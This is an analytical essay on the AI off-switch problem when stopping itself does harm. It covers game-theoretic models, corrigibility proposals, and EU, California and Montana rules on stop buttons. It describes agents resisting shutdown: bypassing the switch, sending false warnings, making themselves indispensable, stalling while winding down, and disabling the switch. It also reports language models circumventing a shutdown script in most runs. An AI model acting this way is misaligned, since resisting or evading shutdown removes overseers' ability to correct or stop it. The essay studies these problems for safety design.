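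Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove a version of this. They replace zero with the human's utility for the status quo, which the robot has to estimate from her earlier choices, and find that an uncertain robot should still defer to a rational human. In their example, the robot proposes a risotto recipe, and if the human rejects it, she keeps the best one she knows. "Status quo" fits this example because rejecting the recipe leaves everything as it was, but it would poorly describe a robot arm that stops with an engine in the air.

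The engine example has very different results depending on U_off and on what she believes about it:

| Utility of being off | What she believes it is | Acting at once | Deferring | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −10 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −10 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −4 |

A cost of 1 might mean that the engine blocks a gangway. She still stops the robot if it has the wrong engine, because that avoids a larger loss of 2. A cost of 10 might mean that the arm drops the engine. If she knows this, she never presses the switch, because letting the robot move the wrong engine loses only 2. Deferring to her then neither helps nor harms.

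In the last row, she thinks stopping has no cost. She presses the switch whenever the robot has the wrong engine, so half the time the outcome is −10 instead of −2. Deferring is worth (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A robot that knew about the cost and cared only about her utility would bypass the switch.

If stopping has a cost c, the agent's incentive to defer to a person who thinks it has none is 1 − c/2. The incentive to defer to a person who knows the cost is the same up to c = 2 and zero beyond that. The first person's mistake therefore does no harm as long as the cost of stopping is lower than the cost of moving the wrong engine, because she would have been right to press the off switch anyway.

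### Zero as a choice of scale

Utility, like reward, has no natural zero, so a modeller can add 10 to the utility of every outcome in the example where being off is worth −10. The right engine is now worth +14, the wrong one +8, and being off 0. She still never presses the switch, and the incentive is still 0.

This also works when the cost of stopping varies from one situation to another. If D = U_a − U_off is how much better acting is than being off, then

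Δ = E[max(D, 0)] − max(E[D], 0)

This is the original formula with D in place of U_a. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are right that setting the value of being off to zero loses no generality, as long as U_a means how much better acting is than being off.

Setting the value of being off to zero does cause a large error if somebody does it because stopping seems harmless and leaves the engines at +4 and −2. The calculated incentive is then 1, when the true one is 0 or −4. This is an easy mistake to make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who uses market research to estimate how much customers value an action. If the designer asks customers how much they would like the engine moved, the answers will be +4 and −2. To apply the theorem, the designer has to ask how much better moving the engine would be than having the arm stop halfway, and the answers to that will be +14 and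 +8.

"The Off-Switch Game" includes an example of a harmful stop. It would be irresponsible, according to the paper, for a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. The paper attributes this to the toddler's poor judgement, but poor judgement matters here because the car is moving, and pressing the switch in a parked car wouldn't hurt anyone.

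Their model of an imperfect human has the same problem. She makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and lets the robot act with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1 and the wrong engine at −2, she stops the robot 88% of the time. If stopping would drop the engine, at a cost of 10, the formula needs U_a − U_off = 8 in place of −2, and she stops the robot only about 0.03% of the time. Someone who applied the formula without this correction would predict that she usually drops the engine even though she knows the cost.

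### The moment of pressing

In the game, the robot asks before it starts and does nothing until the human answers. If the task is to lift an engine onto a bench, the engine is still on the floor when she answers, so it is reasonable to set U_off, the value of being off, to zero. But people also press off switches while a machine is working, and U_off depends on when they do it. It might be 0 before the lift, −10 while the engine hangs in the air, and 0 again once it is on the bench.

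The robot should therefore ask before it lifts the engine, because the incentive to defer is 1 then. Halfway through the lift, the incentive is 0 if she knows the cost and −4 if she doesn't. If a doubt arises during the lift, the robot could lower the engine and then ask, which restores most of the benefit if lowering it is quick and safe.

Waiting for an answer can also do harm. Waymo's cars deferred, in the game's sense, when they asked a remote worker to confirm that they could cross a junction where the traffic lights were out, and some of them blocked traffic while they waited. If each minute of waiting lowers the payoff of deferring by 0.1, ten minutes of waiting cancels an incentive of 1 to defer.

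Benavoli and colleagues add a cost of communication to their model. A robot that is certain what the human wants then never defers to her, even if she is rational, and an uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the cost. The researchers advise a human who wants to keep the off switch not to penalise messages to the robot. She can follow that advice if she chooses whether to count the cost, as with the bother of answering, but it doesn't help when the cost comes from the traffic around a waiting car.

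### When only the robot can see the cost

The robot may have information about stopping that the human lacks. Suppose the robot can detect with its sensors whether the brake is too worn to hold the engine, which is true one time in ten. Being off is worth −10 if the brake is too worn and 0 otherwise. The human knows these odds but not whether the brake is worn, so she still stops the robot whenever it has the wrong engine, because stopping it loses 1 on average and avoids a loss of 2.

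If the robot always defers, the average outcome is 1.5. If it defers only when the brake is good and acts at once when the brake is worn, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. In this example, the robot does best if it sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though it shares her goals and she makes the best decision she can.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study such situations in general. The human and her AI assistant each see only part of the state of the world, and the payoff for being off can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, the assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

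| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the best she can do is approve the code only when her system is version 2.0, for an average of 1. The two of them average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The old code does little harm on the wrong system, and when the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is new.

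Being off has a payoff of zero in this example and in the others that Garber and colleagues work through, so the examples show that private information can make an assistant avoid shutdown, but not that a negative payoff for being off can. Their general results also cover negative payoffs. As in the original game, the best decision depends only on the difference between the payoffs for acting and being off. One can therefore subtract the payoff for being off from both in every state, which makes being off worth zero, and apply the same theorems.

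Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to defer. They also prove that the assistant can always defer if it can tell her everything it has seen. In the engine example, a robot that always reports the state of the brake and then defers also achieves 1.9. So when only the robot knows that stopping would be dangerous, it can tell the human and let her decide.

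Giving her only part of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks her when she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she makes fewer of the decisions. In another game, letting a previously silent assistant send one of two messages changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. A warning light for one kind of dangerous stop could therefore make a robot defer less, though the best achievable outcome would not get worse.

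Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They assume a single round, free feedback, a rational human and a shared payoff. They also note that a payoff function may not capture everything the human wants, so an assistant that bypasses her can be worrying even when doing so maximises the payoff.

### When her answer may be wrong

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) keeps the value of doing nothing at zero but drops the assumption that the robot learns what the human really prefers. It adapts an example by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks her utility is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. Deferring to Alice raises it to 40.5, because she would reject the hotel in the 10% of cases where she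 dislikes it.

Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. This limit is low because Rob is already confident, so asking gained him only 0.5. In the engine example, the robot has much more to learn, and it should defer unless her answer is wrong at least a third of the time.

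A cost of stopping lowers this limit:

| Utility of being off, known to her | Value of deferring | Deferring is better than acting if ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 − 3ε | 33% |
| −1 | 1.5 − 3ε | 17% |
| −10 | 1 − 11ε | 0 |

In the last row, the right answer is always to let the robot finish, so asking can only create an opportunity for a mistake.

Neth's argument depends on the difference between deferring and learning. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information before it decides. But a robot that defers also commits itself to doing what Alice tells it. If it listened to her and then made its own decision, it would expect to do at least as well as it would by deferring, but she would no longer have an off switch.

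Neth points out that an agent can have reason to refuse the information if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly or gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A designer might well want a robot that lifts heavy loads to do the latter.

Neth doesn't estimate how often robots would refuse to defer, and his examples don't involve a harmful stop, but one of his objections applies directly when stopping does harm. The game was appealing because designers would not have to specify the right utility function, since the robot would defer when it was unsure. But if the human's answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, which may be just as hard to get right.

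Suppose the robot has no brake sensor and the human doesn't know that stopping can be costly. If the probability of a worn brake is p, the incentive to defer is 1 − 5p, so deferring is better if p is below 20%. The true probability is 10%, but if the designer has set p to 50%, the robot calculates an incentive of −1.5 and bypasses the switch, even though the true incentive is +0.5.

### Whether to believe the robot

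A robot that says stopping would cause harm may be mistaken, like the one with the wrong figure for its brake, or it may be serving its own goals. In the games of Garber, Benavoli and their colleagues, the robot has no reason to lie because it has the same goals as the human. A real robot might instead have learned to finish jobs because its designers rewarded it for doing so, and false warnings would help it do that. It might even make a warning true by deliberately picking up a load that makes stopping dangerous.

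If the brake is worn one time in ten, the average outcomes are as follows:

| What she does | The robot warns her only when the brake is worn | The robot always warns her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores warnings | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Believes warnings | 1.9 | 1 |

If she believes a robot that always warns her, she never presses the switch, so she is no better off than if she had no switch. With these numbers, she should believe the warnings only if she thinks the robot is at least 56% likely to be honest.

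She can do better if she doesn't have to rely on the robot's report. A separate sensor could show whether the arm is carrying anything, and a technician could test the brake every morning. The designer could also work out in advance how bad a stop would be at each stage of the job.

Even a true warning is a reason to let the robot continue only if stopping it would do more harm. If she thinks the arm is about to hit someone, she should stop it even if it drops the engine. The same reasoning favours a robot that warns her but still obeys. A robot that refuses to stop relies on its own estimates, which may be what has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot overconfident about utility will be hard to correct.

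Obeying does harm when the warning is true and she ignores it, as in the example where deferring was worth −3. But that harm is limited to what the stop can damage. If an engine is hanging over an empty floor, that is mostly the engine. A robot that wrongly refuses to stop may do much more harm. Neth discusses another of Russell's examples, in which a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it carries out the plan without asking and people hate the result, they can't undo it.

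## Requiring that an agent can always be stopped without harm

A robot that picks up a heavy load makes itself harder to stop, whether or not that was the aim. The off-switch game has no rule against this. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) add one, a condition on the value of halting that they call *caution*. It requires the agent to behave so that shutting it down would, on average, leave the human no worse off than some neutral level.

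### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In their model, the agent makes a first decision, the human may then ask it to shut down, and the agent makes a second decision. It then either shuts down or carries on, and the human ends up with utility U. As before, U_off is her utility if the agent is off. Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if she asks for a shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has created certainly shut down. This must hold even in situations where she would not in fact ask.
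- **Vigilance:** she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, carrying on has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- **Caution:** E[U_off] ≥ 0.

Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It violates obedience if it opens a new chat window after the user tells it to stop. It can undermine vigilance by steering the conversation so that the user never wants to stop, even when they should.

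A vigilant human may also request unnecessary shutdowns. The woman in the last section who didn't know that stopping the arm would drop the engine still counts as vigilant, although her request increased the loss from 2 to 10. The definition of vigilance rules out missed shutdowns but not unnecessary ones, so limiting the harm from those depends on caution.

The proof that these conditions are enough is short. Wherever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks and an obedient agent stops, so she gets U_off. In every other situation, she does at least as well as she would with a shutdown. Averaging over all situations gives

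E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, and the second is the caution condition. Carey and Everitt call an agent *beneficial* if E[U] is at least zero.

For example, take an agent that runs a town's water supply and is equally likely to be working properly or to have a fault:

| | Carry on | Shut down | Result with a vigilant human and an obedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
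| Working properly | +6 | +1 | +6 |
| Faulty | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0 | +2.5 |

The agent counts as cautious because shutting it down has an average utility of 0, even though shutting it down when it is faulty does harm. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that can "always" be shut down without disutility, but their formula requires this only on average. An agent would satisfy the formula if 99 stops in 100 left the town better off by 1 and the other left it worse off by 90.

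A stricter condition would require the expected value of U_off to be at least zero given anything the human might know when she decides. The same proof would then show that the agent is beneficial in each of those situations. This seems closer to what people want from an off switch, but few useful machines would meet it. For example, a car on a motorway would fail whenever it was too far from a hard shoulder to stop safely.

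### How an agent can become indispensable

Suppose the water agent is doing a bad job, so letting it continue is worth −3, but stopping it would cut off the water, which is worth −8. A vigilant human does not ask for a shutdown, because −3 is better than −8. The agent is obedient, because it would stop if she asked, but she still loses 3.

The agent may have caused this itself. If the town's staff could still run the pumps by hand, stopping the agent might be worth 0, and she would stop it. Once the agent has replaced the manual controls with software that only it can operate, she leaves it running. The agent has avoided shutdown without lying to or disobeying her. Carey and Everitt added the caution requirement to rule out agents that make themselves indispensable in this way.

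They informally describe vigilance as requiring the human to request shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has negative expected utility. Under that rule, she would press the button and lose 8. Their formal definition compares letting the agent proceed with shutting it down, which is the right comparison when stopping does harm.

Carey and Everitt also examine *non-obstruction*, Alexander Turner's idea of judging whether people are in control by what would happen if they changed their minds. An agent is non-obstructive if, for each change in the human's values and behaviour, she does at least as well by her new values as she would if the agent shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meets this condition for every change that preserves her vigilance if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance.

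This theorem does not involve caution, and Carey and Everitt point out that non-obstruction therefore allows an agent to make itself indispensable. The test compares the outcome with a shutdown, so an agent can make it easier to pass by making shutdown worse. Here the agent passes because carrying on is worth −3 to the town and a shutdown is worth −8. If the town changed its mind and came to value carrying on at −10, the agent would obey the request to stop and pass again, leaving the town with −8.

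### What counts as neutral

Carey and Everitt treat zero as a neutral level of utility. They say this loses no generality, because one can shift any utility function to put the required level at zero. This is correct, but someone still has to choose the level. Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome changes nothing in the off-switch game, but it can make an agent that fails the caution requirement pass it.

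The choice is hard when people already depend on the agent. Suppose the town had a utility of 0 a year when staff ran the pumps and has +5 with the agent. If the staff are still there, stopping the agent returns the town to 0. If they have left, stopping it leaves the town without water for several days, and the town's utility for that year is −50.

| Level that counts as neutral | Stop while the staff are there | Stop after the staff have left |
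|---|---|---|
| Life before the agent | 0, passes | −50, fails |
| Life with the agent running | −5, fails | −55, fails |
| Whatever a stop today would lead to | 0, passes | 0, passes |

The first choice separates an agent the town needs from one it can do without. The second is too strict, since every useful agent would fail it, and the third is too lenient, since every agent would pass.

But even the first choice has a loophole if the agent has been useful for a long time. The utility in Carey and Everitt's model covers the whole outcome, including benefits from before the stop. After 20 years at +5 a year, the agent has provided 100, so a stop that loses 50 still leaves the town at +50, and the agent counts as cautious. A designer could fix this by counting only what happens from the request on. The designer would also need to update the comparison with life before the agent, because a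 town that has doubled in size could not go back to its old pumps. A better baseline is what the town would have now if it had never used the agent, though someone would have to estimate that.

Meeting the condition costs money, for example to pay staff to practise running pumps they rarely touch. If this costs 1 a year and prevents a loss of 50, it pays for itself when the chance of having to stop the agent is above 2% a year. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* uses the term *safety tax* for performance that designers give up for safety. In it, David Thorstad warns that exaggerated fears about shutdown can lead designers to give up too much performance. In this case, the town can at least compare the tax with the harm it prevents.

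### What caution requires designers to know

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet all three conditions. But they point out that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If the designers knew that function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for an off switch, which is supposed to help when they have got the function wrong.

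They also say that obedience depends on what "shut down" means. For a simple system, somebody can pull the plug. But switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. Issuing no further commands falls far short of their ideal, which is for the agent to stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

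An older proposal, *utility indifference*, relies on the assumption that stopping is harmless. It gives the agent a compensating reward when somebody shuts it down, so that the agent gains nothing by preventing the shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, this produces an agent that meets their conditions, with a weaker form of obedience. One of these assumptions is that every policy open to the agent is cautious, so the compensation does nothing to make stopping safe.

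### Writing a utility function for shutdown

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) show that this compensation can even make stopping more dangerous. In their model, the agent has a normal utility function U_N for its work and a *shutdown utility function* U_S that takes over if somebody presses the button. U_S can represent what happens after the halt, for example by giving a low score if machinery doesn't stop safely. To make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, the designers add a correction to U_S equal to the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the shutdown utility it would expect if somebody did.

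Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. With made-up numbers, suppose that software with a safe stop takes slightly longer to write:

| | Software with a safe stop | Software without one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
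| Shutdown utility plus correction | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the safe stop to gain 1 unit because the correction cancels the loss of 1,000. It would also cancel a loss of a million. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent won't accept any loss, however small, to keep its ability to shut down properly. It behaves as if a bad stop did no harm, even though the designers have described the harm correctly.

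*Causal indifference*, a later method that Carey and Everitt describe, removes this fault. The agent plans for both a press and no press, and ignores any influence its actions have on which one happens. If it gives both equal weight, software with a safe stop scores 99 + 0 = 99, and software without one scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent therefore builds in the safe stop, but only if the shutdown utility includes the harm. In Carey and Everitt's theorem about this method, the shutdown utility only penalises failing to shut down, so dropping a load while shutting down would not lower the agent's score. They have to assume separately that the agent's best policies are cautious.

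The designers still have to write a good shutdown utility function. Soares and colleagues assume that they have one but call this assumption unrealistic. A function that only rewards being off is too crude. The Alignment Forum entry *shutdown utility function* describes an agent that might build a second machine to take over all the matter in the universe, to make sure that nobody ever switched the first one back on. The entry suggests that it would be better to use an *abort utility function*, which would reward the agent for safely calling off all its previous plans and actions with little further effect on the world.

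An agent can make this easier by choosing plans that it can abort at any stage. For example, if it starts programs on 50 servers, it could give each program a permit that expires after an hour unless the agent renews it. When the agent stops, the programs stop within the hour. This deals with work passed to other machines, but each program then has its own value of halting, so a program that fills a tank, for instance, should close the valve before its permit expires.

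### Measuring harm against doing nothing

Carey and Everitt suggest that designers could promote caution without knowing the human's utility function by penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. Arbital's *Low impact* describes one such penalty. It treats the outcome of one chosen policy as the result of the AI doing nothing, and penalises any other policy in proportion to how far its expected outcome is from that baseline.

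Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a more detailed method, *attainable utility preservation*. Besides its main reward, the agent has a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. At each step, it compares how well it could do on each of them after taking action a with how well it could do after doing nothing for one step:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

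Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on the i-th extra reward function after taking action a in state s. The agent gets a penalty for breaking a vase because it can then no longer achieve any goal that involves the vase. Five random reward functions were enough to get useful behaviour in the researchers' small test worlds.

An agent that pauses for one step, unlike one that halts, can act again at the next step, and each Qᵢ assumes that it will act as well as possible from then on. If an engine is hanging from a hoist, for example, the agent can pause briefly and still lower it, but it can't lower it after halting.

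The difference also affects whether the agent allows people to switch it off. In one test, a supervisor would shut the agent down unless it disabled the off switch within two steps. With an extra reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on, disabling the switch is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 for the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used by default. The agent can still disable the switch after doing nothing for one step, so doing nothing is worth 249 and the penalty is 1 instead of 250. The version of their agent that learned without a model of the world failed this test.

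Their remedy is for the agent to use a model to predict what would happen if it took an action and then did nothing for several steps, and to compare this with doing nothing throughout. In effect, the agent estimates the value of halting after each action, which it must do to be cautious.

A hoisted engine illustrates both the strength and the weakness of this remedy. Suppose the hoist drops the engine if the agent does nothing, and one extra reward function values an intact engine at 10 and a broken one at 2.

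| Where the engine is | Action | Act, then do nothing | Do nothing throughout | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the floor | Lift it | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| In the air | Lower it to the floor | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| In the air | Nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first penalty usefully discourages the agent from lifting an engine that it would drop if it stopped. A hoist with a good brake would avoid the penalty. But once the engine is in the air, the agent incurs the same penalty for lowering it safely, since doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The agent's main reward may still make it lower the engine, but the penalty discourages it from doing so.

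Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise increases as well as decreases in what the agent can achieve. Otherwise, avoiding shutdown would carry no penalty, because an agent that is on can achieve more than one that is off. In the engine example, a designer could replace "nothing" as the default with a sensible way of stopping, such as lowering the engine and locking the hoist. But in their model, the shutdown state has a value of zero for every extra reward function, so once the agent has reached that state, the penalty doesn't depend on whether it shut down well or badly.

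### Stopping now or winding down

Soares and colleagues ask what an agent on a building site should do when it is ordered to shut down. It could stop controlling its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby. Or it could take down everything it had started to build, which might keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. They add that if the agent has to dispose of dangerous materials before it stops, it may find a harmful way to follow that instruction literally.

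Winding down reduces the harm after the stop, but it gives the agent time to do other harm first. Suppose an immediate stop does harm h and winding down takes T minutes and does no harm if the agent is working properly. If the agent is dangerous, which has probability q, it does harm m per minute until it stops. Winding down is better if

q × m × T < h

If dropping the engine does 10 units of harm, lowering it takes half a minute, and a dangerous agent does 100 units of harm a minute, winding down is better than stopping immediately as long as q, the probability that the agent is dangerous, is below 20%. But a dangerous agent might claim that it needed ten minutes, in which case an immediate stop is better once q exceeds 1%. The estimate of q should also reflect that somebody has just ordered the agent to stop, perhaps because of a fault.

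If the agent decides when it has finished winding down, it can keep delaying the stop by finding more to tidy up. Even an agent with no hidden aims might do this if it has learned to finish its tasks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4.

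Thorstad gives several reasons to be cautious about this result. It came from a single study of one task in which no serious harm was at stake, and one of the thirteen models caused most of the trouble. A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models, and newer models may behave differently. Still, models continued even though stopping was harmless and would only have left questions unanswered. This is modest evidence against letting an agent decide how long it needs.

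Thorstad's definition of the problem requires an agent to shut down on request "in circumstances *C*", because different behaviour may be right in different circumstances. He concentrates on cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In those cases, an immediate stop is almost certainly right, even if it drops an engine or causes a blackout. He doesn't discuss the harm that a stop can cause, but his definition could account for it. One could require an immediate stop if the agent is dangerous and allow half a minute if somebody only wants to install an update. The person who gives the order would have to choose between them, because a dangerous agent would always choose the half minute.

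Some definitions of safe shutdown ignore the delay. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* lets the modeller choose which shutdowns count as "safe states", and the modeller could include only harmless ones. This satisfies caution, but an agent may still resist shutdown for a while before reaching a safe state. The paper does measure how long that takes. If all nearly optimal policies reach a safe state in fewer than N steps on average, then under slightly stricter conditions they need fewer than N + 1 in a sufficiently similar world. One condition rules out "playing dead", or entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but that the agent can leave. A time limit tested in one setting could therefore still hold after small changes, but the limit has to be short to begin with.

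### A stopping procedure outside the agent

Engineers can keep the benefit of winding down without giving the agent control over it by fixing the procedure in advance and running it on a separate system. When somebody presses the button, the agent loses control at once, and a simple program lowers the load and locks the joints. The agent can't prolong this, and engineers can test the procedure many times before anyone needs it.

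Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme suits this requirement, because the policy it imposes on the agent can be a safe stopping procedure rather than a simple halt. The relevant number is then V_stop(s), the value of state s if the stopping procedure takes over. For an aircraft engine in flight, V_halt might be −10 and V_stop close to 0. Carey and Everitt's model also allows for safe stopping, because it separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. A human's command can shut the agent down whatever the agent decides.

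The procedure works only in the states its designers planned for. Cruise's car had a fixed response to a side impact, which was wrong when a woman was under the car. An agent can also accidentally or deliberately enter a state the procedure can't handle, for example by lifting an engine too heavy for the brake to hold.

The separate system would prevent this by checking each action beforehand and allowing it only if the stopping procedure would still work from every state the action could lead to. If the agent starts in a state where the procedure works, it then always remains in one. The collision-avoidance proofs use the same reasoning, since the robot may accelerate only if it could still brake in time.

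This check also avoids part of the difficulty with caution, because it doesn't need the human's whole utility function. The designers only have to list acceptable final conditions, such as an engine on the floor with nobody underneath, and show that the procedure reaches one of them. They could still leave something important off the list. The check would also block useful actions that it couldn't show to be safe, which is another safety tax.

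The approach suits a robot arm because the arm has a limited range of movements and sensors can measure its load. The approach is much harder to apply to an agent that books travel, writes software and gives work to other agents. A separate program would need an up-to-date record of everything the agent had started, and a compensating action for each step where one exists. If the agent writes the record itself, it can leave things out. A system that records every outgoing request would be more reliable, but it might not show what the agent had promised to do next.

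If the stopping program has to understand such promises and decide which to keep, it becomes another capable agent that people need a way to stop. Designers can avoid this by restricting the first agent to tasks that a simple program can wind down. For other tasks, they could have the program freeze what it safely can, such as payments that haven't gone out, and leave the rest to people. Some harm would remain, but the agent would no longer decide how long it kept running.

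A separate procedure also can't make people independent of the agent. For the water supply, the procedure could hand the pumps back to the staff within a minute, but this is useless if nobody knows how to run them. The town could test whether the staff can run the pumps by stopping the agent for an hour every month, at a quiet time and with the agent ready to resume. If the staff struggled, the town would know that the agent was becoming indispensable while there was still time to train more people.

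## Laws and guidance that require a stop button

Lawmakers have begun to require off switches for some AI systems, but the requirements differ on whether the system only has to stop or also has to leave things in an acceptable condition.

### A halt "in a safe state"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates *high-risk* AI systems, including some used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Paragraph 4(e) of the Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

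The company that puts the system on the market (the provider) must either build in a way to stop it or tell the organisation that uses it (the deployer) what to set up. Article 14 requires this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a simple system needs less.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. Because the wording refers to the state of the AI system, a provider could read it narrowly and make sure only that the program shuts down without losing data. A program that controls a power grid could meet that standard even if its shutdown caused a blackout. A broader reading, which includes whatever the system controls, fits the Article's purpose better, since under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Neither reading establishes how long the state has to remain safe.

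A definition could still come from *harmonised standards*. Companies that follow these technical standards are presumed to comply with the law. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to a guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The guide, which isn't binding, repeats the words "safe state" without explaining them. It calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan for restoring the process the system supported. The plan is a good idea because it covers the time after the stop. But immediate deactivation can conflict with a safe state. For example, cutting the power can make a robot arm drop its load. The guide illustrates this measure with a smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's running examples. It explains that a doctor must approve each dose, but not how the patient gets insulin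 while the system is off.

### When the EU duty applies

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 14 unchanged but delayed its start, partly because the standards were late. The duty was meant to apply from 2 August 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, other than machinery, that EU safety law already covers.

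Older designs can stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private grid operator could therefore install a new unit in 2029 without the kind of stop button Article 14 describes.

The Omnibus also clarifies which systems count as *safety components*, which helps determine whether the high-risk rules apply. A system used only to improve efficiency or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore has to ask what would happen if the system stopped working properly, which is close to asking what the value of halting is. For example, a system used only to lower a town's electricity bill is probably exempt, unless its failure could cut off power to a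 hospital.

### California's full shutdown

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required an off switch for the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million, and some models adapted from them.

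Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant ending the training and stopping every copy or adapted version under the developer's control. The duty would not have covered a copy that a power company ran on its own computers.

The bill also required a developer to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when shutting a model down, and to describe in advance the conditions under which it would do so. It didn't require a backup for whatever depended on the model, or a warning to its users.

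A backup can let a developer stop a model on much weaker evidence of danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose shutting down the model immediately has a 50% chance of causing a blackout that does 100 units of harm, while waiting two hours would avoid the blackout. If the model is dangerous, it does 1,000 units of harm an hour until it stops. The expected harm of stopping now is 50, and the expected harm of waiting is 2,000 times the probability that the model is dangerous, so waiting is better if that probability is below 2.5%. If a backup cut the chance of a blackout to 1%, waiting would be better only if the probability were below 0.05%.

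The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources running a customer's models if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The clause about critical infrastructure didn't apply to these shutdowns, so an operator, unlike a developer, would not have had to consider whether stopping a model might cause a blackout.

### What Montana removed

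SB 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), began with a stronger requirement. Under its first version, anyone deploying an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Like the California bill, it required whoever carried out a shutdown to consider the disruption.

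It then went further than California by requiring the deployer to have a fallback mechanism and a plan for continuing operations without the AI, and to review and test both every year. The deployer would have had to follow a practice much like the town's with its pumps.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The version that the Montana Legislature enacted also omits the fallback and the annual test. It requires the deployer only to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline. The policy must take account of a recognised framework for managing AI risk, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

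The enacted law is also narrower. It applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the law doesn't define. The Act mainly protects people's right to own and use computers, and it lists some public interests that could justify restricting this right. The first version listed the ability to shut down an AI system and return infrastructure to human control, but the final version replaced this with the development of a risk management policy.

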